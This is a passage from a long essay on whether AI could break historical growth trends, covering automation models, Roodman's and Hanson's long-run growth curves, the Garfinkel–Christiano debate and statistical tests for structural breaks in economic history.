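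He is right that the speed of automation matters more than the elasticity once automation is nearly complete. His date for robots is much harder to accept. He infers it partly from rapid progress on mental tasks, and offers little evidence that hardware, safety testing and factory construction will keep up. He also accepts that other constraints, such as energy, would limit growth once labour no longer did. Conversable Economist adds that AI can't create more land or natural resources.

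A better reason to doubt that the historical pattern will hold is that past machines had to be designed for each new task. When tractors displaced farm workers, the workers could learn jobs that no machine could yet do. Erusian and Summers-Stay (2019), in *[ACC] Will Automation Lead To Economic Crisis?*, debated whether AI would follow the past trend and agreed that it would not if it could learn a new job as quickly and cheaply as a person can. Engineers would then no longer have to automate the remaining tasks one by one.

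Cost could still slow automation. *AI and Scale* emphasises that adapting a vision system to a task has a fixed cost, which a large firm can spread over more work than a small one. Assuming that computing keeps getting cheaper, it projects that such systems will reach 23% of American firms by 2035. Because those firms employ 60% of workers, this would be quick compared with the spread of steam or electricity, though most firms would still not have the systems.

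### Automating research

The other main objection to the continuity argument is that AI might itself produce the ideas for better machines. Engines replaced muscle and computers replaced routine calculation, but people continued to produce those ideas. The economist Jakub Growiec similarly distinguishes machines that supply physical power from machines that process information, and he treats the digital era as separate from the industrial one.

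In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of economic models, Trammell and Korinek (2023) write that advanced AI could automate research and development "unlike any other technology yet developed". They also warn against treating steady growth as a law of nature, since it is a pattern seen in particular countries during a particular period.

Their review helps separate two effects that people often confuse. In the first, machines replace workers in making goods, including more machines. If machines produced goods worth half their own value each year, and a fifth of those goods were new machines, the stock of machines and the output of the economy would both grow by 10% a year before wear and tear. Growth would be permanently faster, but it would stay at 10%. Runaway growth also requires the second effect, in which research keeps making the machines better.

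Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones showed in 2019 that growth could explode if AI fully automated both production and research, though they also emphasised bottlenecks. Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse go further in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), arguing that AI systems doing research could achieve a century of technological progress within a decade.

Jones, quoted in Conversable Economist, replies that earlier technologies automated parts of research too. Better scientific instruments and computers made researchers far more productive, yet US growth stayed near 2%. This is a fair correction to the claim that old machines only replaced muscle. But those machines automated only some research tasks and left the rest to people, and as the example of the 100 tasks shows, this tells us little about the effect of automating all of them.

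New ideas also tend to become harder to find. In Jones and Tonetti's model, each time the stock of ideas doubles, it takes eight times as much research to keep the stock growing at the same rate. The number of researchers limits growth while people do the research, but once machines do it, new ideas raise output, which pays for more machines to do research. Growth runs away only if this loop outpaces the increasing difficulty of finding ideas.

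Jones and Tonetti express the strength of the loop as a single number. Growth runs away if the number is above one and eventually settles at a constant rate if it is below one. The historical data gave 1.40 in January and 0.95 in March. At 0.95, growth would still rise to 19% a year, but it would take centuries. The computer industry's data gave 2.06, which is close to the runaway economy described at the start, where each doubling of output doubles the growth rate.

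The historical figure is so close to one that small errors matter. Jones and Tonetti provide a rough formula for it:

strength of the loop ≈ (0.5% + automation rate / (1 − elasticity)) / 3%

With an elasticity of 0.3 and their automation rate of 1.7%, the result is just under one. If people had actually been giving up 2% of their remaining tasks each year, it would be 1.12, and growth would run away. At 1%, it would be 0.64, and growth would settle at about 1.8% a year. ChatGPT's estimates can't be accurate enough to distinguish these cases. So even if the rest of the model is right, the history of automation is compatible with both runaway growth and no acceleration at all.

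The model already accounts for this objection by including automated research. Its results are still slow because it assumes that research, like everything else, has weak links, and that machines will take them over at roughly the historical pace. Jones gives the example of computers, which invert matrices very quickly while people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

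### What AI has done so far

AI has recently taken over some of the work in that example. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central claim that certain calculations are hard even to approximate. Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. The same month, OpenAI posted papers with solutions or progress on 372 mathematical problems. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), its model had been given about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each.

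These results show that machines can do more than the routine parts of research. They are weaker evidence about growth, because mathematics has unusually few weak links. A mathematician needs no laboratory, and a computer can check a finished proof. A new drug or battery also needs experiments, factories and often regulatory approval. People did choose the 4,000 problems, but choosing a problem is much less work than solving it.

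Research on AI itself is more directly relevant, since it could feed back into better AI. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. People supervised the work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so the exact number is uncertain. Even so, the increase over those six months was far faster than the historical rate, at which people gave up 1.7% of their remaining tasks a year.

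Its effect on the pace of research may still be modest. If 26% of equally important research tasks became free and unlimited, and researchers moved to the others, research output would rise by about 54% with an elasticity of 0.3, and by about 83% with 0.5. Claude's work is neither free nor unlimited, so the real gain is presumably smaller. But if the share reached 90%, the same change would multiply research output by about 27 with an elasticity of 0.3, and by 100 with 0.5. So if the share keeps rising, the effect in a few years could be much larger than it is today.

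Growth figures show little sign of AI so far. The economist Jason Furman, in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), calls the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". He estimates that building data centres has raised US output by about 0.3%, or 0.6% if the accompanying stock market boom is included. This increase comes from spending on AI, and doesn't show that AI has made anyone more productive.

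Furman's findings fit the continuity argument, but they would also fit the early years of a break. Steam and electricity both took decades to have their main effects, and in the weak-links model most of the gain comes at the end. The findings count against Jones and Tonetti's fast case as a description of the present. In that simulation, growth starts at 4.2% a year in 2020 and passes 6% by 2030, an acceleration that should already be obvious.

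Economists also disagree about AI's near-term effect on productivity growth. Jones and Tonetti cite a 2024 estimate by Daron Acemoglu that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year over a decade. Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his assumptions and arrived at 0.7 points a year. The higher figure is more than half of average US productivity growth since 1950, but an increase of that size would still be far too small to mark a new era.

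In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue that people and organisations will determine the pace of change more than the technology does. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, and they take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research. But they see a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones, and they think institutions will need time to change how they work.

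Jones and Tonetti's list of tasks leaves out slow institutions, a weak link that could hold back growth even if AI could do every task on the list. It's less clear that they would hold it back for long. Unlike the owners of steam-powered factories, new firms organised around AI would have no old premises to replace, but they would still have to deal with customers, suppliers and regulators who had not reorganised.

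## One accelerating curve or a few separate steps?

Whether automation belongs to the industrial era matters only if growth has separate eras. Researchers who model all of history with one equation disagree about whether it does. Some fit a smooth curve on which growth speeds up as the economy gets larger. On that curve, farming and industry are small deviations, and no single technology matters much, because people who missed one discovery would have made others. The alternative is a series of steps, each with its own constant growth rate. In that model, a few breakthroughs caused the accelerations, and most other inventions only sustained the existing rate.

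### The doomsday equation

The best-known smooth curve appeared in the journal *Science* in November 1960, when von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, in *Doomsday*, calculated that the world's population would approach infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. According to Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, they fitted their curve to 24 historical estimates of population. Their equation was

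growth rate = constant × population<sup>k</sup>

If k is zero, population grows at a constant rate. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, gives a best-fitting value of about 1, which means the growth rate doubles whenever the population does.

When k is exactly 1, each doubling takes half the time that remains before doomsday. There were 67 years left in 1960, and the population was doubling about every 30 years. By 2016 it should have been doubling every five years, and by the end of 2025 every six months. A year before doomsday, the world would have had about 200 billion people, but it had a little over 8 billion.

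The exact date was a joke. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, quoted in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), explains that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday and that the paper gave a margin of error of five and a half years. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* reported that von Foerster did not really believe the population would become infinite. *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (Rocha, 2026) adds that he expected social, biological or ecological limits to prevent this.

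Still, the curve predicted world population well for decades. Umpleby lists a 1987 follow-up in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", and Willms notes that population was ahead of the curve even in 1994, halfway to doomsday. Yet the growth rate had peaked at 2.1% in 1968, according to *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020), and it has since halved. By 1994 the curve required growth of about 3% a year, and actual growth was well below 2%. The total stayed close to the curve for years after the growth rate had started to fall, so a good fit to past totals is weak evidence that a trend is continuing.

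### More people, more ideas

Von Foerster and his colleagues argued that growth can depend on population size because people interact, for example by copying one another's inventions. Michael Kremer turned this into an economic theory in 1993. In his theory, more people come up with more ideas, and one person's use of an idea doesn't stop others from using it. In a Malthusian economy, better ideas then lead to more people.

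Suppose every million people think of enough improvements each year to raise food production by 0.01%. A world population of one million then grows by 0.01% a year. When it reaches two million, people think of twice as many improvements, which everyone can use, so growth rises to 0.02%. This is von Foerster's equation with k equal to 1. If ideas get harder to find as people use up the easy ones, k is smaller, but growth still accelerates as long as k is above zero.

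Kremer tested the theory on his million-year population series. Roodman reports two of his estimates of the exponent, 1.03 and 1.22.

Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* argues that the theory is too simple. He applies it, in a way he admits is unfair, to an imagined world of 10,000 BC with today's population. If ideas get even slightly harder to find, the theory implies that these billions of foragers would soon innovate faster than we do. Roodman replies that economists count institutions and culture as part of technology, and that a world with more people also has more societies trying out different arrangements. That is a fair defence of population as one influence on growth, but it is harder to accept that population explains nearly all of the difference between 10,000 BC and 1950.

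### Roodman's curve

Roodman applied the same idea to gross world product, because he thinks output is a better measure of the capacity to innovate. He illustrates the feedback with an economy that has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, people invest enough to double all four. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, which is like adding a second copy of the economy. Doubling technology doubles output again, because the better methods work in both copies.

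Output is now four units, so people can invest four times as much. In the next generation each input rises from two units to six, and output rises from four to 36. Output grows fourfold in the first generation and ninefold in the second.

Standard growth models, such as Robert Solow's, avoid this result and produce steady growth by assuming that technology and the workforce grow at fixed rates, whatever happens to output. Roodman shows that once output can affect every input, steady growth almost never occurs. Instead, the economy either accelerates towards infinity or decays.

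Roodman also wanted to allow for plagues, wars and lucky inventions. In his model, roughly,

growth rate = constant × output<sup>B</sup> + a fixed rate of decay + random shocks

A shock in one year changes output, which changes growth in all later years. One estimate, based on data from 10,000 BC to 2019, puts B, the scale effect, at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. In a separate fit, AI Impacts gets a similar result, 0.5 to 0.75.

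With a scale effect of 0.55, each doubling of output multiplies the growth rate by 2<sup>0.55</sup>, or about 1.46, so each doubling takes about 68% as long as the one before. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019. If the pattern held from there, the next doublings would take 13 years, 8.9 years, 6.1 years, 4.1 years and so on. Counted from 2000, infinitely many doublings would take a total of 19 / (1 − 0.683), or about 60 years, so output would become infinite around 2060.

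Roodman's own median date for output becoming infinite is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. It is earlier because the fitted curve has run ahead of the actual economy. To become infinite in 2047, output would have to double within about nine years of 2019, starting with growth of about 6.5% a year. Actual growth averaged about 3.7% a year from 2000 to 2019.

The date also depends on the data. Roodman gets 2041 if he adds Deevey's figures for the time before 10,000 BC, and 2060 if he also uses annual figures after 1950. He gets 2175 from population data alone. Errors in the ancient figures matter little. When he raised or lowered the whole series in line with HYDE's error ranges, the date stayed between 2043 and 2050. Recent data matter more, since the median date is 2031 with a series that stops in 2000, and adding the next 19 years of data delays the predicted explosion by 16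 years.

### Are farming and industry only ripples?

One of Roodman's charts plots output against the number of years left until 2047. Both scales are logarithmic, so the distance from 10,000 to 1,000 years before 2047 equals the distance from 1,000 to 100. Output follows a nearly straight line on this chart, and the agricultural and industrial revolutions appear as small deviations from it, which he calls "gentle ripples".

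The chart makes the steps look more gradual than they were. The 9,000 years before 1047 take up as much width as the 900 years from 1047 to 1947, so even a sudden change around 1800 is spread over a large part of the page. Roodman also took the end date from his fit to the same data. Hanson prefers to plot growth rates against output, which requires no end date, though he concedes that the result looks noisier.

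Roodman's simulations are a better test. He ran the model 10,000 times from 10,000 BC with different random shocks, and actual output mostly stayed between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulated runs. But the simulated histories vary so much that this is not a very demanding test. In one set of 20, output became infinite before 3000 BC in one run and had not done so by AD 5000 in others. The median date for output becoming infinite was AD 1527.

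He then tested whether the model could have predicted the industrial revolution by fitting it to data up to 1700 and simulating the next 120 years. Actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulations. He repeated the test for 1870 and 1913, using all earlier data each time, and actual output was again above the 90th percentile. If the model were right, these percentiles should be spread evenly and be independent from one date to the next. Roodman takes three high results in a row as a strong sign that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past.

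The model works less well for the distant past. When Roodman included Deevey's figures and annual data after 1950, it implied a 98% chance that an economy starting where ours did a million years ago would never take off. Humanity may have been very lucky, but Roodman also suggests that the same equation can't describe growth before and after people had language. By leaving out the earlier period, he concedes that the curve may have had at least one break.

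### Hanson's growth modes

Robin Hanson instead makes the breaks central. He treats the world economy as a combination of sectors, each growing at its own constant rate. A fast-growing sector can be too small to notice for centuries and then overtake the rest. He calls these sectors growth modes, and the table gives his preferred estimates from May 2000.

| Mode | Doubling time | Growth per year | Became dominant |
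|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 0.0003% | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | 0.08% | 4856 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 11% | AD 2020 |

The 2020 date and six-year doubling time in the last row result from how Hanson combines the modes. They look wrong because industry transformed the world long before 2020 and world output has never doubled in six years.

He first simply added them up. A plain sum switches quickly from one mode to the next, but growth actually rose gradually between about 1600 and 1900. To match this, he needed a fourth mode with a doubling time of 58 years, which he found hard to interpret. So he replaced the sum with a formula that can make a transition fast or slow:

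total output = (old mode<sup>a</sup> + new mode<sup>a</sup>)<sup>1/a</sup>

If a is 1, this is ordinary addition. If a is very large, the economy jumps to whichever mode is bigger. If a is close to zero, the change is extremely slow. Hanson's best estimate of a is 2.4 for the move to farming and 0.094 for the move to industry. He explains the difference by noting that farmers and hunters competed for land and labour, whereas better farming freed workers for industry, and industry improved farming.

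In this formula, the economy's growth rate is a weighted average of the growth rates of the two modes. The modes have equal weight when they are the same size, which Hanson dates to 2020. Growth should then be halfway between 0.08% and 11% a year, or about 5.5%. When he wrote, world output was doubling about every 15 years, or growing at a little under 5% a year, so on his estimates the transition was almost half complete. The next table gives the growth rates his estimates imply for other years.

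| Year | Weight of the industrial mode | Growth of world output per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1500 | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| 1700 | 4% | 0.5% |
| 1800 | 9% | 1.1% |
| 1900 | 23% | 2.5% |
| 2000 | 45% | 5.0% |
| 2100 | 69% | 7.7% |
| 2200 | 86% | 9.5% |

For the period since 1500, Hanson's step is so gradual that it barely counts as one. The weight of the industrial mode takes more than four centuries to rise from 10% to 90%, and growth keeps accelerating throughout. Hanson's *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing* presents the same idea as a forecast that the world is still slowly approaching a doubling time of about six years.

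The fit also doesn't identify the modes. Hanson added the labels afterwards, and he doubts that "industry" is right for the last one, because much of today's non-farming economy would then have to belong to the old mode. He looked for something that grew at the new speed before the whole economy did. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since around 1750, when world output took about a century to double. Hanson infers, "only weakly", that networks of specialists who share knowledge may be the source of modern growth. If he is right, the steam engine would not be the cause of that growth even under the step model.

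The hunting mode is less well supported. With the arithmetical error in Hanson's population figure for 750,000 BC corrected, the population grows quickly to nearly ten million, then falls by more than half before farming. Average growth over the two million years stays about the same, but the figures no longer show a steady mode.

In *Testing My Growth Model*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson writes that his model predicts a smooth acceleration from about 100,000 to about 5,000 years ago, and he welcomes evidence that modern behaviour developed gradually. But his own estimates, including a value of 2.4 for *a*, imply that the weight of farming rises from 10% to 90% in only about 2,400 years. Gradual development of behaviour over tens of thousands of years therefore doesn't support the version of the model he fitted.

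### A forecast from three steps

In his forecast, Hanson assumes that the next transition will resemble earlier ones. Farming doubled output about 250 times as fast as hunting, and industry about 140 times as fast as farming. He adds a comparison from biology: the largest animal brains doubled in size about every 34 million years, and the hunting economy doubled about 150 times as fast. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by each of these ratios gives a doubling time for the next economy of between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks.

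The close agreement is misleading because it comes from three ratios, one of which compares brains with economies, and from an industrial growth rate that nobody has observed. The plain sum of four modes fits the data almost as well, with an average error of 1.8% instead of 1.7%, and gives possible doubling times from about two and a half weeks to four years.

The forecast also changed from version to version. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, Hanson (1998) described a possible new growth mode within about 50 years, with a doubling time between one month and four years. By May 2000, the doubling time had fallen to a week or two and the time frame had lengthened to the next century. In the abstract of what appears to be a later version, Hanson gives a doubling time "measured in days, not years", but adds that the evidence only weakly suggests this.

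The timing is even less certain. If the industrial mode had lasted for as many doublings of world output as hunting or farming, the next mode would already have arrived in 1976 or 1996. The same calculation using the growth of brains gives 2072. When Hanson used only data up to 1900, he estimated almost the same speed for the industrial mode, but its date of dominance moved from 2020 to 2060. The model would then have predicted a 22-fold rise in output during the twentieth century, but output in his series rose 37-fold.

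### Garfinkel's test and Christiano's reply

Garfinkel concluded that history offers very little support for a smooth accelerating curve before industrialisation, mainly because the population figures are poor, but also because they don't clearly show one. He estimated the exponent in von Foerster's equation using data from 10,000 BC onwards, adding one date at a time. The estimate was not reliably above zero until the data reached about 1750. For data up to 1700, the likely range was −0.2 to 0.5.

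When he gave more weight to growth rates that cover longer periods, the exponent was above zero for most of the series, but largely because of one figure, the growth rate between 10,000 and 5000 BC. Without that figure, there was no evidence of acceleration until roughly the industrial revolution.

Adding modern data doesn't settle the question either. Garfinkel points out that if the population had stayed constant until 1700 and then grown by a steady 2% a year, the same test would still give a positive exponent. So Kremer's fit to the whole series is compatible with a single break in the growth rate.

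Paul Christiano, who defends the smooth curve, accepts that the figures from AD 1 to 1500 are too unreliable to show acceleration. But he thinks that throwing out bad data should move us back towards whatever we found most plausible beforehand, which for him is continuous acceleration because it needs fewer assumptions. A model with three steps needs three growth rates and the dates when they change. With so many adjustable numbers, we should expect it to fit better, and any particular set of them was less likely to be right before we looked at the data.

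Christiano also thinks that we take the idea of separate steps seriously only because historians already talk about revolutions. If we distrust the historians' numbers, he argues, we can't rely on their stories about revolutions either. The growth rate has risen continuously since 1500, the period with the best data, and this looks nothing like a jump from one constant rate to another.

Garfinkel replies that a change from one kind of economy to another could easily take a few centuries and look messy in world totals, because it would reach different countries at different times. European contact with the Americas also spread potatoes and maize across the Old World, which raised populations for reasons that had little to do with a long-run trend. He thinks growth before industry was probably irregular rather than constant, but stayed below some rough ceiling.

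Garfinkel bases his case for a break largely on evidence other than the growth figures. Farming economies got almost all their energy from plants, animals, wind and water. China had perhaps thirty times as many people as Britain and similarly advanced technology, yet the industrial revolution began in Britain. In modern times, South Korea may have grown about ten times as fast as North Korea for long periods, so institutions can hold back growth regardless of population size. Garfinkel suggests that a similar barrier may have held back every country before industry.

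Christiano objects that a long list of differences makes a sudden break less likely, since the differences would all have to appear at once. If they appeared at different times, growth would accelerate smoothly. Garfinkel answers that the changes may have triggered one another, as trade, high wages and coal-burning machines did in Robert Allen's account.

Christiano is right that extra parameters count against a model, but the smooth curve is simpler partly because it leaves so much out. The local start of industrialisation is also a problem for the curve. Christiano treats Britain's lead over China as random variation and thinks China would probably have industrialised within some centuries anyway. He may be right, but then the curve can't explain the event that matters most to the argument.

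### Error terms and explosive steps

Roodman criticised the test on two other grounds. The first is that Garfinkel often asked whether growth rises in proportion to population, an exponent of 1, when a forecast eventually reaches infinity with any exponent above zero. Garfinkel accepted this. The point also weakens his result, because his range of −0.2 to 0.5 includes steady growth but goes nearly as high as Roodman's own 0.55. The figures before 1700 are therefore too imprecise to distinguish steady growth from acceleration close to Roodman's estimate.

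Roodman's second point is that a good model must also include a description of what the noise should look like, because any curve fits any data if we explain away every gap as noise. Suppose someone fits an S-shaped curve that levels off in 1950, but the population keeps growing. Every later figure will be above the curve, and errors that all point the same way are a sign that the curve has the wrong shape. Kremer checked his errors for such patterns, but Hanson and most other authors did not.

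By this standard, Hanson's comparison of the two approaches is unfair. He found that the best hyperbolic curve missed the data by 10% on average and reached infinity in 2004, but it was a plain curve that left out how shocks build up over time. Roodman's version has only four parameters and fits much better. It still fails the same check, because its errors are high three times in a row in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries and low in recent decades.

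Roodman concedes that it is "quite plausible" that growth accelerates in episodes, and he puts significant weight on the possibility that the episodes are all in the past. But he knows of no simple theory that produces them. Garfinkel points to models in which industry overtakes farming once technology reaches a certain level, though he doesn't fully believe any of them.

Roodman adds that a series of steps can also lead to an explosion. If each growth mode were 150 times as fast as the last and lasted for ten doublings, the industrial mode would take 63 years, the next five months, the third a day, and the fourth ten minutes. Infinitely many modes would fit into less than 64 years. Hanson himself thinks it unreasonable to expect an endless series, and supposes that growth would run into physical limits within a few decades of the next mode.

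Garfinkel agrees that two past jumps are a reason to take a third seriously, and thinks a simple extrapolation would put the chance of at least one more above 50%. But the next one could be thousands of years away, and two cases are too few to say much about the odds.

The two views also overlap. In a passage that Econlib quotes, Hanson proposes that each new mode begins when the previous one reaches "a certain enabling scale", so size matters in his account too. Christiano accepts that farming could have caused a real break, because the food people grew could increase faster than the food they found. The economic historian Anton Howes, commenting on Garfinkel's post, describes growth as a series of one-off gains, which looks smooth when the gains come close together but has periods of stagnation when they are far apart. A curve and a series of steps could then describe the same history at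 different levels of detail.

### The slowdown since the 1960s

The last sixty years are the best-measured part of the record, and none of these models fits them well. Population growth has halved since 1968, and growth in world income per head fell by more than half after the post-war boom. Total output growth then recovered somewhat as China and other poor countries caught up, but it did not return to its post-war peak. The table compares recent growth with what each model implies for about 2019.

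| Model | Quantity | Growth implied by the model | Actual growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Foerster's equation | Population | 13% | 1% |
| Roodman's curve to 2047 | Output | 6.5% | 3.7% |
| Hanson's combined modes | Output | 5.5% | 3.7% |

Hanson's figure includes De Long's adjustment for new goods, but actual growth is still too low even with the same 0.7 percentage points added. Christiano likewise notes that the slowdown is unexpected under both Hanson's model and the smooth curve.

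A simpler step model explains the slowdown better. If industrialisation raised growth to a new level and then stopped raising it, world growth would rise while countries were industrialising and fall as they finished. One commenter on Garfinkel's post suggests that people have already made most of the transformative discoveries, so growth will eventually fall towards zero. The slowdown fits that too, but sixty years of data aren't enough to distinguish a lower steady rate from the start of a long decline.

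Defenders of the smooth curve can call the slowdown a pause. Roodman notes that earlier slowdowns ended in new bursts of innovation, and says this one might be permanent or might last a century. Christiano expects acceleration to depend on how many times output doubles rather than how many years pass. Output now doubles several times in a lifetime, so on that view decades of slower growth today count for more than centuries of it in the ancient world. He therefore raises his estimate of the chance of stagnation, and sums up the historical evidence for acceleration as "maybe, maybe not".

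*1960* (Alexander, 2019) gives a more specific explanation based on Kremer's mechanism. It argues that the feedback between population and technology broke when societies stopped having more children as they grew richer. Better technology still raised output, but the extra output no longer led to as many extra people to think of new ideas. This fits the timing of the fall in population growth and explains why von Foerster's equation failed. It fits the leading economies less well, because American income per head has grown at much the same rate for two centuries, so there was no acceleration before 1960 for the change to interrupt.

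If the explanation is right, extending the old curve to 2047 makes little sense, because the process that produced it has stopped. Roodman reads the infinities as a sign of instability, not as a literal forecast. When he added natural resources that economic activity uses up, the simulated economy accelerated as before and then collapsed. He thinks AI is the most plausible cause of another explosion, and Alexander explains how it could restart the feedback by letting people spend money on AI researchers instead of waiting for the population to grow. We can't tell from curves fitted to ancient population figures whether AI can do that.

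## What evidence would tell one break from another

World totals mix places that changed at different times, which is one reason fitting curves to them has settled so little. Researchers can also use narrower tests to date a change in growth, look for its cause or measure how sudden it was. Each test needs data that exist for only some of the cases.

### Breaks in a long series

A structural break is a date when the process behind a series changes, for example when average growth moves to a new rate. Breaks are hard to see because growth varies so much from year to year. In *Six Centuries of British Economic Growth*, Crafts and Mills (2016) looked for breaks in annual estimates of output from 1270 to 1913, most by Stephen Broadberry and his co-authors. In these data, the variance of actual growth is 35 to 250 times the variance of trend growth.

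They fitted trends in which the growth rate changes at a few dates and is constant in between. The table gives their results for the period after the Black Death.

| Series | Breaks | Growth in each period, % per year |
|---|---|---|
| Output per person | 1663, 1707, 1822 | 0.03, 0.84, 0.27, 1.03 |
| Total output | 1476, 1781 | −0.15, 0.60, 2.04 |
| Industrial output per person | 1663, 1822 | 0.15, 0.63, 1.62 |
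| Total industrial output | 1446, 1781 | −0.34, 0.67, 2.66 |

Output per person accelerated twice, in 1663 and 1822, and the margins of error for neighbouring periods don't overlap. But total output has no break in 1663, and it accelerated in 1781 instead of 1822. The date of the industrial break therefore depends on which series we use.

The result also depends on how the break dates are chosen. Crafts and Mills picked theirs by eye, starting from Broadberry's account of the period, because the automatic methods assume that one year's error is unrelated to the next, which was plainly untrue here. They mention an earlier study that allowed exactly two breaks, used data up to 2011 and put the breaks in 1582 and 1853. Picking a date because growth seems to change there also makes the change look more significant than it is. Kremer (1993) warns of this in his own tests on world population, which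 found a break in 1800 when the data stopped in 1960, but not in the full series.

To judge whether a break is real, we also need to know how the economy responds to shocks. After a bad harvest, output might return to its old path within a few years, or it might stay lower for good. If shocks are permanent, a run of good luck can look like a break. The typical yearly shock to output per person in the British model is about 5.5%. If such shocks never faded, chance alone could easily have raised output per person by 40% between 1663 and 1707, when the trend rose by about 45%.

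Crafts and Mills tested whether shocks were permanent and concluded that they faded in every period. But when they treated all the years after 1663 as a single period, the test could no longer rule out permanent shocks. The argument is a little circular, because including the breaks makes the shocks look temporary, and the breaks are significant only if the shocks are temporary. With a more flexible trend that needs no break dates, no two periods differed significantly. The evidence for the nineteenth-century acceleration is stronger than for the one in 1663, because the later acceleration lasted and also appears in estimates from wages and population.

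The same method can identify a one-off gain. By these estimates, the Black Death raised output per person by 36%, after which growth returned to 0.03% a year. Crafts and Mills assumed the same growth rate before and after the plague. When they estimated the rates separately, the two differed by about 0.2 percentage points a year, just short of statistical significance. Wages, by contrast, had fallen back to their 1300 level by 1630.

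Tests like these need yearly, or at least ten-yearly, figures over a long period. Such figures exist for industrialisation, electricity and computing, and for printing in a few countries. For farming there are only radiocarbon curves and rough population figures, and for fire and language there are no data to test.

### Patterned errors and wrong dates

The Durbin–Watson statistic is a quick check for patterned errors, which are a sign that the fitted curve has the wrong shape. It is about 2 when each error is unrelated to the one before, and closer to 0 when errors in the same direction follow one another. Kremer's main regressions of population growth on population, which cover a million years, give values between 0.84 and 1.10, which suggests that he left out a bend in the curve. Allowing for breaks in 200 BC and 1970 raises the value to 1.73.

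His regression on evenly spaced periods of about 200 years scores 2.42, though it has only eleven data points. A score above 2 means errors tend to alternate, and a mistake in a single population figure has this effect. If the figure is too low, growth seems too slow before that date and too fast after it.

How much an error in a population estimate changes the growth rate depends on the length of the interval. Kremer gives average population growth of 0.037% a year from 10,000 BC to AD 1 and 0.073% from AD 1 to 1600, which looks like a doubling. The table shows how these rates change if the standard population figure for AD 1, which is very uncertain, is wrong by a factor of 1.5 in either direction.

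| Population in AD 1 | Growth before AD 1 | Growth from AD 1 to 1600 |
|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.033% | 0.098% |
| 170 million (standard) | 0.037% | 0.073% |
| 255 million | 0.042% | 0.048% |

Growth might have tripled or hardly changed. The same error changes the later growth rate much more than the earlier one because it is spread over 1,600 years instead of 10,000.

Wrong dates can also make a break appear where there was none. Suppose a population grows by a steady 0.1% a year for 2,000 years, and archaeologists count the settlements of year 1,000 but date them to year 1,300. Growth will then seem to be 0.077% a year before the count and 0.143% after it. Imprecise dates can hide a real break. A population that doubled in 50 years grew by 1.4% a year, but if dating errors spread the finds over 400 years, growth would look like 0.17% a year.

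### Growth before and after, place by place

To find out what caused a change in growth, it helps to compare places that adopted a technology at different times, because the date of the change alone doesn't establish its cause. If growth rises soon after adoption in each place, whatever the century, a worldwide change such as a warmer climate is a less likely cause.

Suppose growth rises from 0.3% to 0.9% a year in the regions that adopt a technology, and from 0.3% to 0.5% in those that don't. The simplest estimate of the technology's effect is the difference between the two increases, 0.4 percentage points. That estimate is too low if the other regions also benefited, perhaps through cheaper goods, and too high if the adopters drew people away from them, as printing cities probably did. Researchers also need earlier figures to check that the adopters weren't already growing faster.

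This test works best for farming, because farming reached some European regions more than a thousand years after others, and population typically boomed after it arrived. The test can't be applied to fire or language, since nobody can say when a particular group adopted either. It can be applied to industrialisation, because countries industrialised at different dates, but it works less well there because the later ones copied British machines and sold their goods to a richer world.

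AI may be a hard case because it is spreading fast. If every rich country adopts it within a few years, none of them can serve as a comparison. Economists could compare firms or industries instead, but a firm can grow by taking customers from its rivals while total output stays the same.

### Regions cut off by rising seas

If larger populations come up with more ideas, farming and industry might both have come from a single feedback between population and technology. To test this, Kremer looked for regions that had started with similar technology and then lost contact. Around 10,000 BC, melting ice raised the seas and separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. According to Henrich (2004), people probably walked to Tasmania from the mainland about 34,000 years ago.

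A larger region would have started with more people, so on this theory it should have advanced faster. The table compares population densities around 1500 with those Kremer's model predicts. He set the strength of the feedback so that the model would match the Old World's density.

| Region | Land, million square km | People per square km, c. 1500 | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 |
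| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |

Kremer ranks the four regions' technology in the same order as their land area. The Americas had farming and cities, mainland Australians were foragers, and Tasmanians had fewer kinds of tools. If size made no difference, the chance of this order would be 1 in 24. The people of Flinders Island, a small island near Tasmania, died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. Adding the island to the ranking lowers the chance to 1 in 120.

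But four or five regions are a tiny sample. Density doesn't clearly separate Tasmania from Australia, and archaeologists dispute how many tools the Tasmanians had lost. If we count those two as a tie, the chance rises to 1 in 12. Larger regions also tend to have more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate, so land area could matter even if population did not. Kremer's comparison leaves out New Guinea, which is about a tenth the size of Australia. New Guineans domesticated crops independently and Australians did not, although New Guinea was never as isolated.

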